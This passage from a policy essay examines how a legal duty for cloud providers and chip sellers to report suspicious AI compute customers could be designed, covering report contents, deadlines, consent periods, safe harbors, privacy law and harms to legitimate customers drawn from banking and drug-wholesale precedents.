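Publicity seems to have helped. NCMEC named 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked a location, and in April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley questioned eight companies about their reporting. By August all eight had made changes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people check web matches before it files them, X.AI gives the user's name and login address, and Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better location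 data. Grassley chairs the committee and had an incentive to call this a success, and NCMEC had already noticed improvements at Amazon, Grindr and X.AI in the first months of the year. Still, the changes are specific, and publishing a list of poor reporters takes an authority very little effort.

### What a usable report contains

A law requiring computing suppliers to report suspicious use should make the essential fields of each report compulsory. British officials who read banks' reports cannot "interpret, assume, or infer anything" from them, according to the National Crime Agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025). Officials reading about unfamiliar chips would need even more explanation.

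| Part of the report | What the supplier should give | What would make it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names and registration numbers of the customer, its owners, directors and reseller; the paying account; login addresses | Only the name of a shell company |
| Dates | When each event happened and when the supplier noticed it, with the time zone | One "incident date" that nobody defines |
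| Computing | Chip model, number of chips, hours ordered or used, and the data center | "Large GPU order" |
| Facts behind the suspicion | What the customer said and what the records show | A list of red-flag numbers |
| Innocent explanations | Those the supplier considered, and why it could not confirm them | Nothing, so that the analyst has to start again |
| Preserved data | What the supplier has kept, and until when | "Records retained as required" |

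The Stanford researchers found that police could act more easily on reports that included the file itself, the IP address it was uploaded from and an explanation of what the stated time referred to. A digital fingerprint of the file was not enough. A cloud provider should likewise attach the invoice and the emails instead of summarizing them.

A report on the company that wants 1,000 H100s through a reseller in Singapore might read, with the names filled in:

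> The customer was registered on February 3, 2027. On April 5, it ordered 1,000 H100s for twelve months and named a local software firm as the user. That firm's director told us on April 15 that it had ordered nothing. The deposit came from a Hong Kong trading company that does not appear in the ownership papers. The customer calls this company an investor but has sent no agreement. The deposit could still be a private investment. Service has not started. We are keeping the application, emails and payment records until April 2028.

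The sentence about a private investment weakens the report but belongs in it, because an analyst who knows that the supplier could not rule out an investor will look for the investment agreement first.

Preserving records matters because authorities are often slow to request them. Companies that reported child abuse material once had to keep it for only 90 days, and the Stanford researchers found that it was often gone by the time police asked for it. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, extended the period to a year. Filing a report automatically counts as a request to preserve the material. Computing suppliers could follow the same rule for account, payment, login and usage records. Copying everything a large AI developer stores would be expensive and far more intrusive, so it should require a separate court order.

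### Deadlines, and whether to keep serving the customer

American banks have 30 days to report a suspicion, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have given cloud providers 15. A customer with 1,000 H100s can use 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days, about a quarter of what DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model. Thirty days is rather long, but a deadline of two or three days would produce reports that nobody had checked. Ten working days from the alert to the decision seems reasonable, with one extension for a customer that is still collecting documents. The ten days should start when the alert is raised, so that a supplier can't gain time by leaving it unopened. If somebody's life is threatened, the supplier should call the police the same day.

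The supplier also has to decide what to do with the customer in the meantime. One model is the request for consent that British banks make to the National Crime Agency before a suspect payment. Under section 335 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the agency has seven working days to refuse, counted from the first working day after the request, and a refusal starts a further period of 31 days. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the police can use this time to seek orders freezing the property, and a bank that goes ahead anyway risks committing an offense. The Gambling Commission warns casinos that they cannot simply choose to report after a transaction instead of requesting consent first.

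This procedure would suit chip sellers well. A shipment, like a payment, is a single act on a known date, and the seller cannot take it back. A cloud provider sells a continuing service that it can cut off at any time, so it has less need to wait for permission. Its request would also be harder to write, because the National Crime Agency considers only specific future acts and suggests that requests for a series of acts cover no more than 12 months. A request to supply 1,000 H100s until June 30 would be specific enough, but a request to keep a customer would not.

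Consent can also tempt companies to skip their own checks. The National Crime Agency complains that some companies ask for it because they could not finish checking a customer, and stresses that consent provides a defense to a criminal charge but does not approve the deal. A cloud provider that could not discover who owned its customer might do the same. The law would also have to specify how consent relates to export licenses. If a provider already has "knowledge" that it serves a restricted customer above the November 2026 limit, receiving consent after a suspicion report would not obviously replace the license it needs.

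Holding an order can hurt both the provider and an honest customer. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 1,000 chips bring in $60,000 a day. Seven working days usually take at least nine calendar days, so the provider would lose more than half a million dollars in revenue, and the customer might miss a product launch. In Britain, the number of consent requests rose 81 percent in a single year before the pandemic fully took hold, and the UK government (2023) found that many of these requests gave the police no chance to seize criminal assets. It has since exempted several kinds of transaction from the consent requirement.

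A consent rule for computing should probably cover only chip shipments, new rentals above a size limit and large expansions of existing rentals. If a job is already running, the provider should normally let it run until the authority orders a stop, unless continuing would itself be illegal or endanger someone. A sudden shutdown would alert a dishonest customer to the suspicion, and it would harm any customer whose work was legitimate.

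### Questioning a customer without tipping it off

Tipping off means telling a customer that the supplier has reported it or is considering a report. American banks may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have filed a SAR on it, and British law makes tipping off a crime in many circumstances. TLT's *Important update to the DAML regime* describes banks as walking a tightrope while they wait for consent, because the customer wants to know where its money is.

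Cloud companies are used to contacting customers about abuse. Google Cloud, for example, tells customers when it detects abuse on their accounts, asks them to fix it and hears appeals if it suspends a service. This makes sense because the customer is often a victim. When Google detects cryptocurrency mining, someone has usually broken into the account first. A ban on all contact after a report would leave such customers unwarned while the intruder ran up their bills. The ban should therefore cover only disclosure of the report, leaving a supplier free to send security warnings and ask ordinary questions.

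If a provider asks every customer above the size limit about its owners, at sign-up and whenever the payer changes, the questions don't show that it suspects any one of them. The supplier should ask most of its questions before the officer decides whether to report, because a burst of new questions after a report is much more likely to reveal it. It should also tell as few employees as possible about a report, since an account manager who doesn't know can't disclose it by accident.

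A delay can also reveal the supplier's suspicion. If large orders normally take two days, a customer whose order takes three weeks will guess that it is under suspicion. The supplier could publish a longer review time for all large orders, but honest customers would then wait longer without benefiting. If a customer asks what is happening, staff can say "we have not finished reviewing your order", which is true and reveals little. They should not invent a chip shortage, because the lie would be hard to defend if the customer turned out to be honest and sued.

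### What a safe harbor should cover

A reported customer might sue the supplier for breach of contract, breach of confidence or defamation. A safe harbor protects a supplier that meets set conditions from such claims. American law gives banks broad protection for the suspicious activity reports (SARs) they file, and limits the liability of companies that report child abuse material.

A US safe harbor for cloud providers also has to deal with privacy law. The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits companies that offer computing to the public from giving customers' records to the government without legal process. It has exceptions, including one for emergencies and one for reports to NCMEC, but none for a suspicion that a customer is a front for a barred developer. A cloud provider might therefore take a legal risk by giving BIS some of the voluntary tips it welcomes. A new reporting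 law would need to expressly permit the disclosure and list the records it covers.

The conditions for legal protection are harder to write. The REPORT Act protects NCMEC's contractors from lawsuits unless they act with malice, reckless disregard or negligence. A negligence exception would be too wide for suspicion reports, since nearly every innocent customer could argue that the supplier had been careless. But unconditional protection would cover a batch like Amazon's. A reasonable middle course would protect an honest report that a person had reviewed, even if it was wrong, and exclude reports that the supplier filed recklessly or knew were false.

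Suppliers will also worry about incriminating themselves, because a provider that reports a customer of two years reveals that it served that customer throughout. The law could state that a report is not by itself evidence that the provider knew of the misuse earlier, while leaving the authority free to prove that knowledge from other documents. It should not excuse a provider that helped the customer avoid detection and reported the misuse only when an inspection was imminent. A provider that keeps a service running because the authority wants to watch the customer also needs protection, and should ask for the request in writing.

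### Who should receive the reports

BIS understands chips and can refuse licenses, penalize companies and add them to the Entity List. The police can get search warrants and respond to danger at any hour, but few officers could judge whether a chip order makes sense. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute could help with technical questions, such as whether a customer's explanation of its training run is plausible. But the Atlantic Council describes them as testing and research organizations, and they are poorly suited to investigations.

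Suppliers should not have to choose among these bodies. A salesperson who suspects a front company can't be expected to know whether its backers want to evade export controls or attack a hospital. One office could receive every report and use the report's misuse code to forward it to the agency with the right powers. NCMEC does this for child abuse reports and has law enforcement partners in 170 countries and territories. A new office could share NCMEC's weaknesses, though. The Stanford researchers found that low pay made it hard for NCMEC to keep technical staff and slowed improvements to its systems.

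BIS is the obvious place for such an office as long as export controls are the main concern. But BIS also decides suppliers' license applications and can fine them, which gives suppliers a reason to say as little as possible. Britain's financial intelligence unit sits inside the National Crime Agency as "an independent and autonomous unit". A similar unit inside BIS, with its own budget and limits on using reports against the companies that file them, would reduce the conflict between BIS's roles.

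Even a good central office would not replace an emergency call. The National Crime Agency tells people who file suspicious activity reports that these are not crime reports, and that they still need to report any crime to the police. A form for reporting suspicious computing use should put the emergency number at the top.

### Sharing suspicions with other suppliers

Suppliers could catch customers that split orders between them by sharing information directly with each other. They already share some information about child abuse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images and videos, and at the end of 2025 it shared more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies. Its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list.

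A suspicion about a customer can soon prove wrong, as when a start-up with puzzling owners turns out to be harmless a week later. An image fingerprint is more reliable, because the image is the same wherever it appears and three reviews can establish what it is. If five large cloud providers shared a list of doubtful customers, one analyst's mistake could shut a harmless start-up out of most of the market. Competition authorities would probably object to such a list too.

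Suspicions about customers should therefore go through the authority, which could name confirmed front companies to suppliers but only ask privately about unconfirmed ones. Direct sharing between suppliers makes more sense for technical signs of an attack, such as a hacker's internet address. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange these signs from some lawsuits and antitrust claims. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only until September 2026. The Atlantic Council argues for a permanent law and a dedicated center for sharing information about threats to AI systems.

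The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have let cloud providers suggest a consortium as an alternative to its customer checks. The Institute for Security and Technology and the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, began studying how such a consortium might work against foreign hackers. A consortium could agree on common forms and share examples with customers' names removed, which would help small providers without creating a shared blacklist.

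### One customer, two endings

Suppose a law requires a report when there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, and applies the British consent periods to new rentals above the size limit. On Monday, April 5, 2027, the reseller in Singapore sends the provider the order for 1,000 H100s, which is large enough to set off an alert. On April 6 an analyst finds that the customer is two months old and that two holding companies with unclear owners control it. On April 7 the provider sends its standard questions about owners and users, and allows a week for answers.

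| Date | The answers clear the customer | The provider files a report |
|---|---|---|
| April 14 | After signing a confidentiality agreement, the customer names its parent, a Danish drug company, and the research team that will use the chips | The customer names a local software firm as the user and sends incomplete ownership papers |
| April 15 | The analyst finds the holding companies in the parent's published accounts and reaches the head of research through its switchboard | The software firm's director denies placing the order, and the billing team traces the deposit to a Hong Kong trading company |
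| April 16 | The named officer closes the alert and records the reason in three sentences | The officer files the report, preserves the records and asks for consent to start the service |
| April 19 | Service starts | The seven working days begin, and the reseller hears only that the review is not finished |
| April 23 | The customer's first week passes normally | The authority learns that another provider received a similar order from the same director in March, and refuses consent |
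| May 23 | The parent company has paid the first bill, as the customer said it would | The 31-day period ends, and the provider declines the order because the ownership papers are still incomplete |
| July 19 | The analyst checks that the owners, payer and user are the same as in April | The authority tells the provider that investigators are using its report, but nobody has yet proved who was behind the order |

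The honest customer waited two weeks, partly because it would not name the user at first. It had a good reason, since a drug company may not want competitors to know what it is working on. The confidentiality agreement solved the problem.

In the other ending, the match on April 23 depends on the report including the director's name. The customer's name alone would have produced no match, because the March order came from a different shell company. The match also depends on somebody at the authority reading the report in time. Under the British rule silence counts as consent, so if nobody had read the report by the evening of April 27, the provider could have switched on the chips the next morning.

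## Protecting legitimate customers

The Danish company's two-week wait is one of the milder harms a reporting duty can cause an honest customer. A supplier can also turn the customer away, give its business details to a government, or distrust it because of where its owners come from. If only large suppliers can afford the checks, customers will also have fewer companies to choose from. The best evidence on refusals comes from banking and medicine, where duties to report suspicions are decades old, while the evidence from computing is newer and much more limited.

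### Refusals in banking

De-risking means dropping whole groups of customers instead of assessing each customer's risk. Money-transfer firms are the best-known victims. A migrant in London who sends $200 a month to Mogadishu uses a small firm, which needs a bank account. The bank earns little from that account and has to check it carefully. In 2013 Barclays told most of its money-transfer clients that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil, the largest firm sending money to Somalia, had to go to court for a temporary order to keep its Barclays account open.

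In 2015, the World Bank surveyed money-transfer companies for the G20. Of the companies that answered, 28 percent had lost access to bank accounts, as had 45 percent of their agents. The true shares may be lower, because companies with a grievance were more likely to answer. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks and estimated in 2018 that 80 percent of those along the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because of the extra oversight those customers attracted. This is stronger evidence, since the banks were describing their own policy and the reason for it.

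Banks are more likely to delay a charity's transfers than to close its account. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, which represents nonprofits, published a survey of 305 American charities that work abroad. Two-thirds had some trouble with banks, 37 percent had transfers delayed, and about 6 percent had lost an account.

The US Treasury's 2023 De-Risking Strategy, ordered by Congress, concluded that profit was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers. It recommended more consistent supervision and looked for ways to give charities and money-transfer firms longer notice before banks close their accounts.

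If cloud providers reason the same way, they will drop the wrong customers. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a foreign researcher who rents one H100 all year pays about $21,900. A provider that keeps a tenth of that as profit earns $2,190, so a $3,000 ownership check would turn the profit into a loss. A front company that rents 1,000 chips would still be profitable after the same check.

### Opioid orders and blocked medicine

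Drug wholesalers are in some ways a closer comparison than banks, because they sell goods and have to decide whether to ship. Federal rules require them to run a system for detecting suspicious orders and to report any they find to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Under the rules, suspicious orders are those of unusual size or frequency and those that deviate substantially from a normal pattern. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the DEA's position that a wholesaler must also stop such an order unless it investigates and dispels the suspicion.

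For years, wholesalers shipped enormous quantities of painkillers. In 2022 the three largest agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years and to monitor orders more strictly. They set a threshold for each pharmacy and type of drug, and block orders above it. They don't tell pharmacies the details, because a dishonest pharmacist who knew the threshold would order just below it. This secrecy also prevents honest pharmacists from planning their orders around the threshold.

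One of the drugs affected is buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe to treat opioid addiction. A pharmacy that takes on many addiction patients will order much more of it, and a size or frequency test will flag those orders. Hannah Cooper and colleagues interviewed pharmacists in Appalachian Kentucky for a 2020 study and found that some limited buprenorphine or turned away new patients for fear of exceeding a cap. In a 2021 telephone audit of 921 pharmacies in counties with many overdoses, Neda Kazerouni and colleagues found that about one in five would not dispense the drug. The audit could not separate wholesalers' limits from other causes, such as pharmacists' dislike of treating addiction. In 2024, the DEA and the health department responded to the problem by asking wholesalers to re-examine their thresholds for these medicines.

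The interviews are good evidence of how order limits harm patients, but nobody has counted how many patients went without treatment as a result. The lesson for cloud and chip suppliers is to ask a customer about a sudden increase in orders rather than block it, because a start-up that goes from 100 chips to 800 after raising money looks much like a front company that has finished testing its supplier.

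### Delay

A delay can harm a customer as much as a refusal when the customer's plans depend on a date. In 2006 and 2007, HSBC delayed four transfers for a British couple, Jayesh Shah and his wife, while it reported its suspicions and waited for consent. The Shahs said the delay led to trouble with the authorities in Zimbabwe and cost them more than $300 million. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that the bank could be required to prove that its staff had really been suspicious. The bank proved this at trial, and the Shahs lost in 2012. A customer can suffer a heavy loss even when its bank has done what the law requires, and may need years to find out why.

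One lawsuit can't show how common such losses are. The charity survey is better evidence of their frequency, but it concerns delayed wire transfers, which differ from delayed training runs.

### Privacy, and India's customer records

In April 2022 India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centers, cloud companies and VPN companies to keep records of their customers. (A VPN, or virtual private network, hides users' internet addresses from the sites they visit.) The records must include the customer's verified name, address and telephone number, its "ownership pattern" and its purpose in hiring the service. Companies must keep them for at least five years after the customer leaves.

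ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN responded by removing their servers from India that summer, and Proton VPN followed in September, so India did not get the records. Several continued to offer Indian internet addresses from servers in other countries.

The order almost certainly caused the withdrawals, since the companies announced their reasons and left around the deadline. But the withdrawals are weak evidence about large computing rentals. VPN companies sell anonymity, and many promise to keep no logs, whereas a company that rents 1,000 chips signs a contract and usually pays by invoice. The large cloud companies stayed in India. The customers most like VPN users are individuals who rent a server or two, such as a journalist who handles leaked documents.

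Large customers worry more about trade secrets. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes French AI experts warning President Macron that the American plan for reports on foreign training runs raised privacy and trade-secret concerns and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suspect that the French start-up Mistral, which would have had good reason to object, influenced the complaint. The proposal never took effect, so nobody knows how many foreign customers would have left.

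### Suspicion by nationality

Sixteen days before the November 2026 rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its data center partners to limit their Chinese business. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) states that cloud providers had to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia's sales staff conveyed the requirement verbally, for new contracts only, and the company neither confirmed nor denied it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* adds that operators now have to track the Chinese share of their business.

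A quota like this is a poor way to find misuse. A provider at 48 percent would have to refuse a Chinese furniture shop that wanted enough chips to put the provider over the limit, while a provider at 10 percent could accept a large front company and stay under it. Nvidia later warned customers that the new rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). A cautious provider that heard both messages might well drop all its Chinese customers, including those far below the legal limit.

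The accounts of the quota come from five unnamed sources cited by one newspaper. They are fair evidence that a dominant supplier used nationality as a measure of risk, but they do not show how many lawful customers lost service. American companies have made similar mistakes before while trying to comply with export rules. General Motors, for example, paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a Justice Department case over its demands for extra documents from some non-citizen workers.

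### Compliance costs

Large suppliers can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Suppose two compliance officers and their software cost $500,000 a year. That is 5 percent of revenue for a provider with sales of $10 million, but 0.005 percent for one with sales of $10 billion. The larger company would need more officers, but probably not a thousand times as many.

In 2023, the industry made a broader case against proposed customer checks for cloud companies in a White House advisory committee report co-written by Amazon's security chief. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* quotes the report's conclusion that the checks would do "more harm than good". The committee expected the checks to raise privacy concerns, help Chinese cloud companies and create more business for sellers of false identities, and it expected skilled state hackers to evade them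 easily. It also feared that liability and a shortage of staff would discourage small and medium-sized companies from investigating abuse of their own networks.

A senior official replied that "in most industries, responsible companies understand who their customers are". Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity official, expected the checks to be very expensive, since similar ones had cost banks billions. He thought the security benefit might justify the expense, but wanted to know whether something cheaper would work just as well.

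The cost was still uncertain when the Commerce Department published its proposal in January 2024. Allison and Triolo pointed out that providers would need new procedures to learn how customers trained and tested their models, and would have to rely largely on what customers told them. They doubted that industry complaints would stop the plan, partly because it would at first affect only a few foreign developers.

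These are all predictions, many of them from companies that would have had to pay. The committee, which included a Microsoft representative, approved its recommendations unanimously, so Microsoft's 2026 proposal for compulsory checks and reports appears to be a considerable change of position.

### Barred business and lawful business after November 2026

The November rule covers licensing, not reporting, but its first weeks show how suppliers behave when a mistake about a customer could be expensive. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro passed the message on to buyers, but nobody outside the companies knew whether the halt was temporary.

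Part of the problem was confusion. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) quotes a cloud executive who complained of "no guidance on execution" and said that nobody knew how to apply for the license, although the 90 days had already begun. Some banks also became nervous and stopped about $500 million of credit for Aolani, a Singapore company that planned to rent chips to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes data center operators with Chinese tenants trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

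SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or canceled since the rule, according to a news summary of its article, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The total includes both delays, which may end when BIS explains the licensing process, and cancellations, which probably won't be reversed. It also doesn't separate business the rule was meant to stop from other business. Some hypothetical customers and the real ByteDance project show why that distinction matters.

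| Customer | What happens | Did the rule aim at this? |
|---|---|---|
| A Beijing developer renting 2,000 H100s in Johor | The provider gets no license and ends the service | Yes |
| ByteDance, through Aolani | Banks withhold credit for the project | Largely, if the project would have needed a license |
| A Malaysian hospital buying servers for its own research | Nvidia does not let the order ship | No, although the hospital's supplier may need a license |
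| A Chinese furniture shop renting 40 H100s in Singapore | The provider drops all its Chinese customers | No, because 40 chips are far below the limit |

Only the last two rows show harm to honest customers. The $12.58 billion total overstates the cost of regulation because it includes losses from activity the rules are meant to stop.

The gloomiest forecast, reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), is that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". It comes from an unnamed source who used to manage a data center project in Malaysia. The source also said that operators had reserved about half of their planned electricity for Chinese clients and sometimes ordered power mainly to fix its price, so the lost half may be mostly barred business or data centers that nobody was certain to build. A property consultant in Johor gave a milder account,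 saying that investors had become "more selective" and avoided projects that depended heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply.

There is good evidence that lawful buyers faced delays, because the halt covered four whole countries. The rule was only 16 days old on December 5, so it was too early to say how many would lose their orders.

### When a supplier becomes a government agent

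The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a cloud provider opens a customer's folder for its own reasons and finds plans for an attack, it has not violated the amendment. But if the provider searches as the government's agent, the search must be reasonable and will often need a warrant.

In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court considered where that line falls. Federal rules required railroads to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and permitted tests in some other situations. The court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them and reserved a right to the results. It then upheld the tests as reasonable without a warrant, given the danger to the public.

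A duty to report is easier to defend in court than a duty to search. In United States v. Stevenson (2013), a federal appeals court held that AOL did not become a government agent by having to report the child abuse images it found in emails, because it had chosen to scan for them. A computing law that required providers to scan customers' files for signs of misuse would be much closer to the railroad case. If a court rejected the search, it might also exclude the evidence, which could benefit the most dangerous customer.

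Requiring suppliers to hand over billing records carries less legal risk than requiring detailed activity logs. The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment protection for the records their banks keep about them. In 2018 it declined to extend this reasoning to a phone company's long-term records of where a customer had been. Invoices are much like bank records, but minute-by-minute logs of a customer's activity are harder to classify. Suppliers also have rights. In 2015 the court struck down a Los Angeles law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object first. An authority that wants more records after a report should therefore give the supplier a way to challenge the demand, except in emergencies.

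These rules mostly protect American customers. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's home in Mexico. A Shenzhen company with no real connection to the United States would probably struggle to rely on it.

### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects only people's data, but a report on a company usually contains some, such as directors' names and employees' login addresses. A supplier needs a legal basis to collect and disclose this data. An EU or national law requiring the report could provide one. A US law alone could not, and a foreign authority's demand does not automatically justify sending the data abroad. US law might therefore require an American-owned data center in Frankfurt to report a customer to BIS when it has no clear right to do so under European law. An agreement between governments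 would be the cleanest solution, perhaps with the report going to a German authority first.

The regulation also requires suppliers to collect no more data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep everyone's communications records for at least six months. The court has since been more lenient about records of who customers are than about records of what they do online. It would probably uphold a duty to keep the names of large customers, but a duty to keep every customer's login history for five years would risk being struck down.

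People can normally ask a company for the data it holds on them, which would let a suspicious director discover a report. Legislators may restrict this right to protect an investigation, but they have to write the restriction into law.

### Safeguards and their costs

Limiting full ownership checks to large rentals protects the most customers for the least money. Renting 758 H100s, the November rule's limit, costs about $16.6 million a year at $2.50 per chip-hour. If the checks began there, nearly every university laboratory and young company would be exempt. But suppliers would learn less about small customers, some of whom are dangerous.

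The law should also say that filing a report does not oblige the supplier to close the account. American banks have no general duty to close an account after filing a suspicious activity report, but some do so after several reports because keeping the customer looks careless. This safeguard lets some guilty customers keep their accounts, and it cannot apply where continuing to serve the customer would be illegal. It is also easy to evade, since a supplier can say it closed the account for commercial reasons. Requiring the supplier to record its reason when it closes an account would at least give an examiner something to check.

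Customers who lose service should normally be told why and be able to appeal. British payment companies generally have to give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing an account opened since April 2026, with exceptions for suspected crime. A cloud provider could often say "we could not confirm who owns your parent company" without revealing that it had filed a report. An honest customer can respond with evidence, though a front company may return with better forgeries. Where the reason has to stay secret, an independent reviewer could read the file and tell the customer only the result. Reviewers with the necessary technical knowledge and security clearance will be expensive, so this kind of appeal is best reserved for closures and long delays.

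Under limits on inspecting content, suppliers could check only identity, payment and usage records unless the customer consented, a court ordered an inspection or there was an emergency. They would then miss some evidence of misuse, such as plans in an unencrypted folder. Limits on keeping data could also cause them to miss evidence, because an old file may contain the name of a director who connects two shell companies. A supplier could keep the names of owners, directors and payers for several years after clearing a customer, but delete passport copies and descriptions of unreleased products within months. That would preserve most of the useful links while leaving much less for a thief to steal.

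A ban on using nationality as the only ground for suspicion must still let suppliers ask where a customer is headquartered, because BIS bases its license requirements on that. Suppliers do not need to know where an engineer was born. The law could forbid them to report or refuse anyone merely because of the citizenship, birthplace or language of its owners and staff. It could also say that a Chinese headquarters is not suspicious in itself when the rental is lawful. Suppliers would lose an easy way to screen customers and would have to ask every large customer the same questions. Some would turn customers away by claiming to have run out of chips, which would be hard to disprove in a single case.

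Feedback from the authority would help suppliers stop suspecting customers who turn out to be harmless. If a short reply takes 15 minutes, 4,000 replies take 1,000 hours, or about half of one analyst's working year. Even an agency with 40 analysts could spare that time, though investigating the reports first takes far longer. A reply could leak to the customer, and "no further interest" does not mean that the customer is innocent. The authority could delay replies in active cases and explain that a reply means only that its inquiry has ended.

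The authority should publish how many reports each supplier filed, how many customers then lost service, and how many closures the supplier or a reviewer reversed. Breaking the figures down by customers' country of headquarters would help expose a hidden nationality ban. This would take little extra work because suppliers need these records anyway, but a small provider's figures could identify its customers, so the authority would have to combine some of them. A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that a supplier makes excellent decisions or that customers can't find its appeal process.

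### Weak duties and blanket bans

Supporters of a strong reporting duty can reply that honest customers also suffer when suppliers report too little. A government that can't tell which companies in a country are front companies may restrict the whole country, so a hospital there may have to wait for its servers because other buyers hid who they were. The November rule's license requirement for five countries fits this account, and so does Malaysia's admission that it lacked proper records of chip customers.

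Events a few days later support the reply. On November 24 the United States blacklisted seven companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Malaysia then advised its data centers not to serve those seven, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). A blacklist doesn't restrict other customers, but someone has to identify the companies to put on it, and suppliers' reports are one way to do that.

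Banking is the main reason to doubt that a strong duty to report would protect legitimate customers. American banks have had such a duty for decades, backed by large fines, and they still dropped whole categories of customers, such as charities and money-transfer firms, because they feared penalties for keeping a bad customer and lost little by refusing a good one. A strong duty on computing suppliers would produce the same behavior unless suppliers could keep customers they had properly checked without risking a penalty. The government would also have to act on what the checks found. If BIS continued to hold up servers for a Malaysian hospital after its supplier had verified the owners, the building and the use, the hospital would have given up some of its privacy without any benefit.
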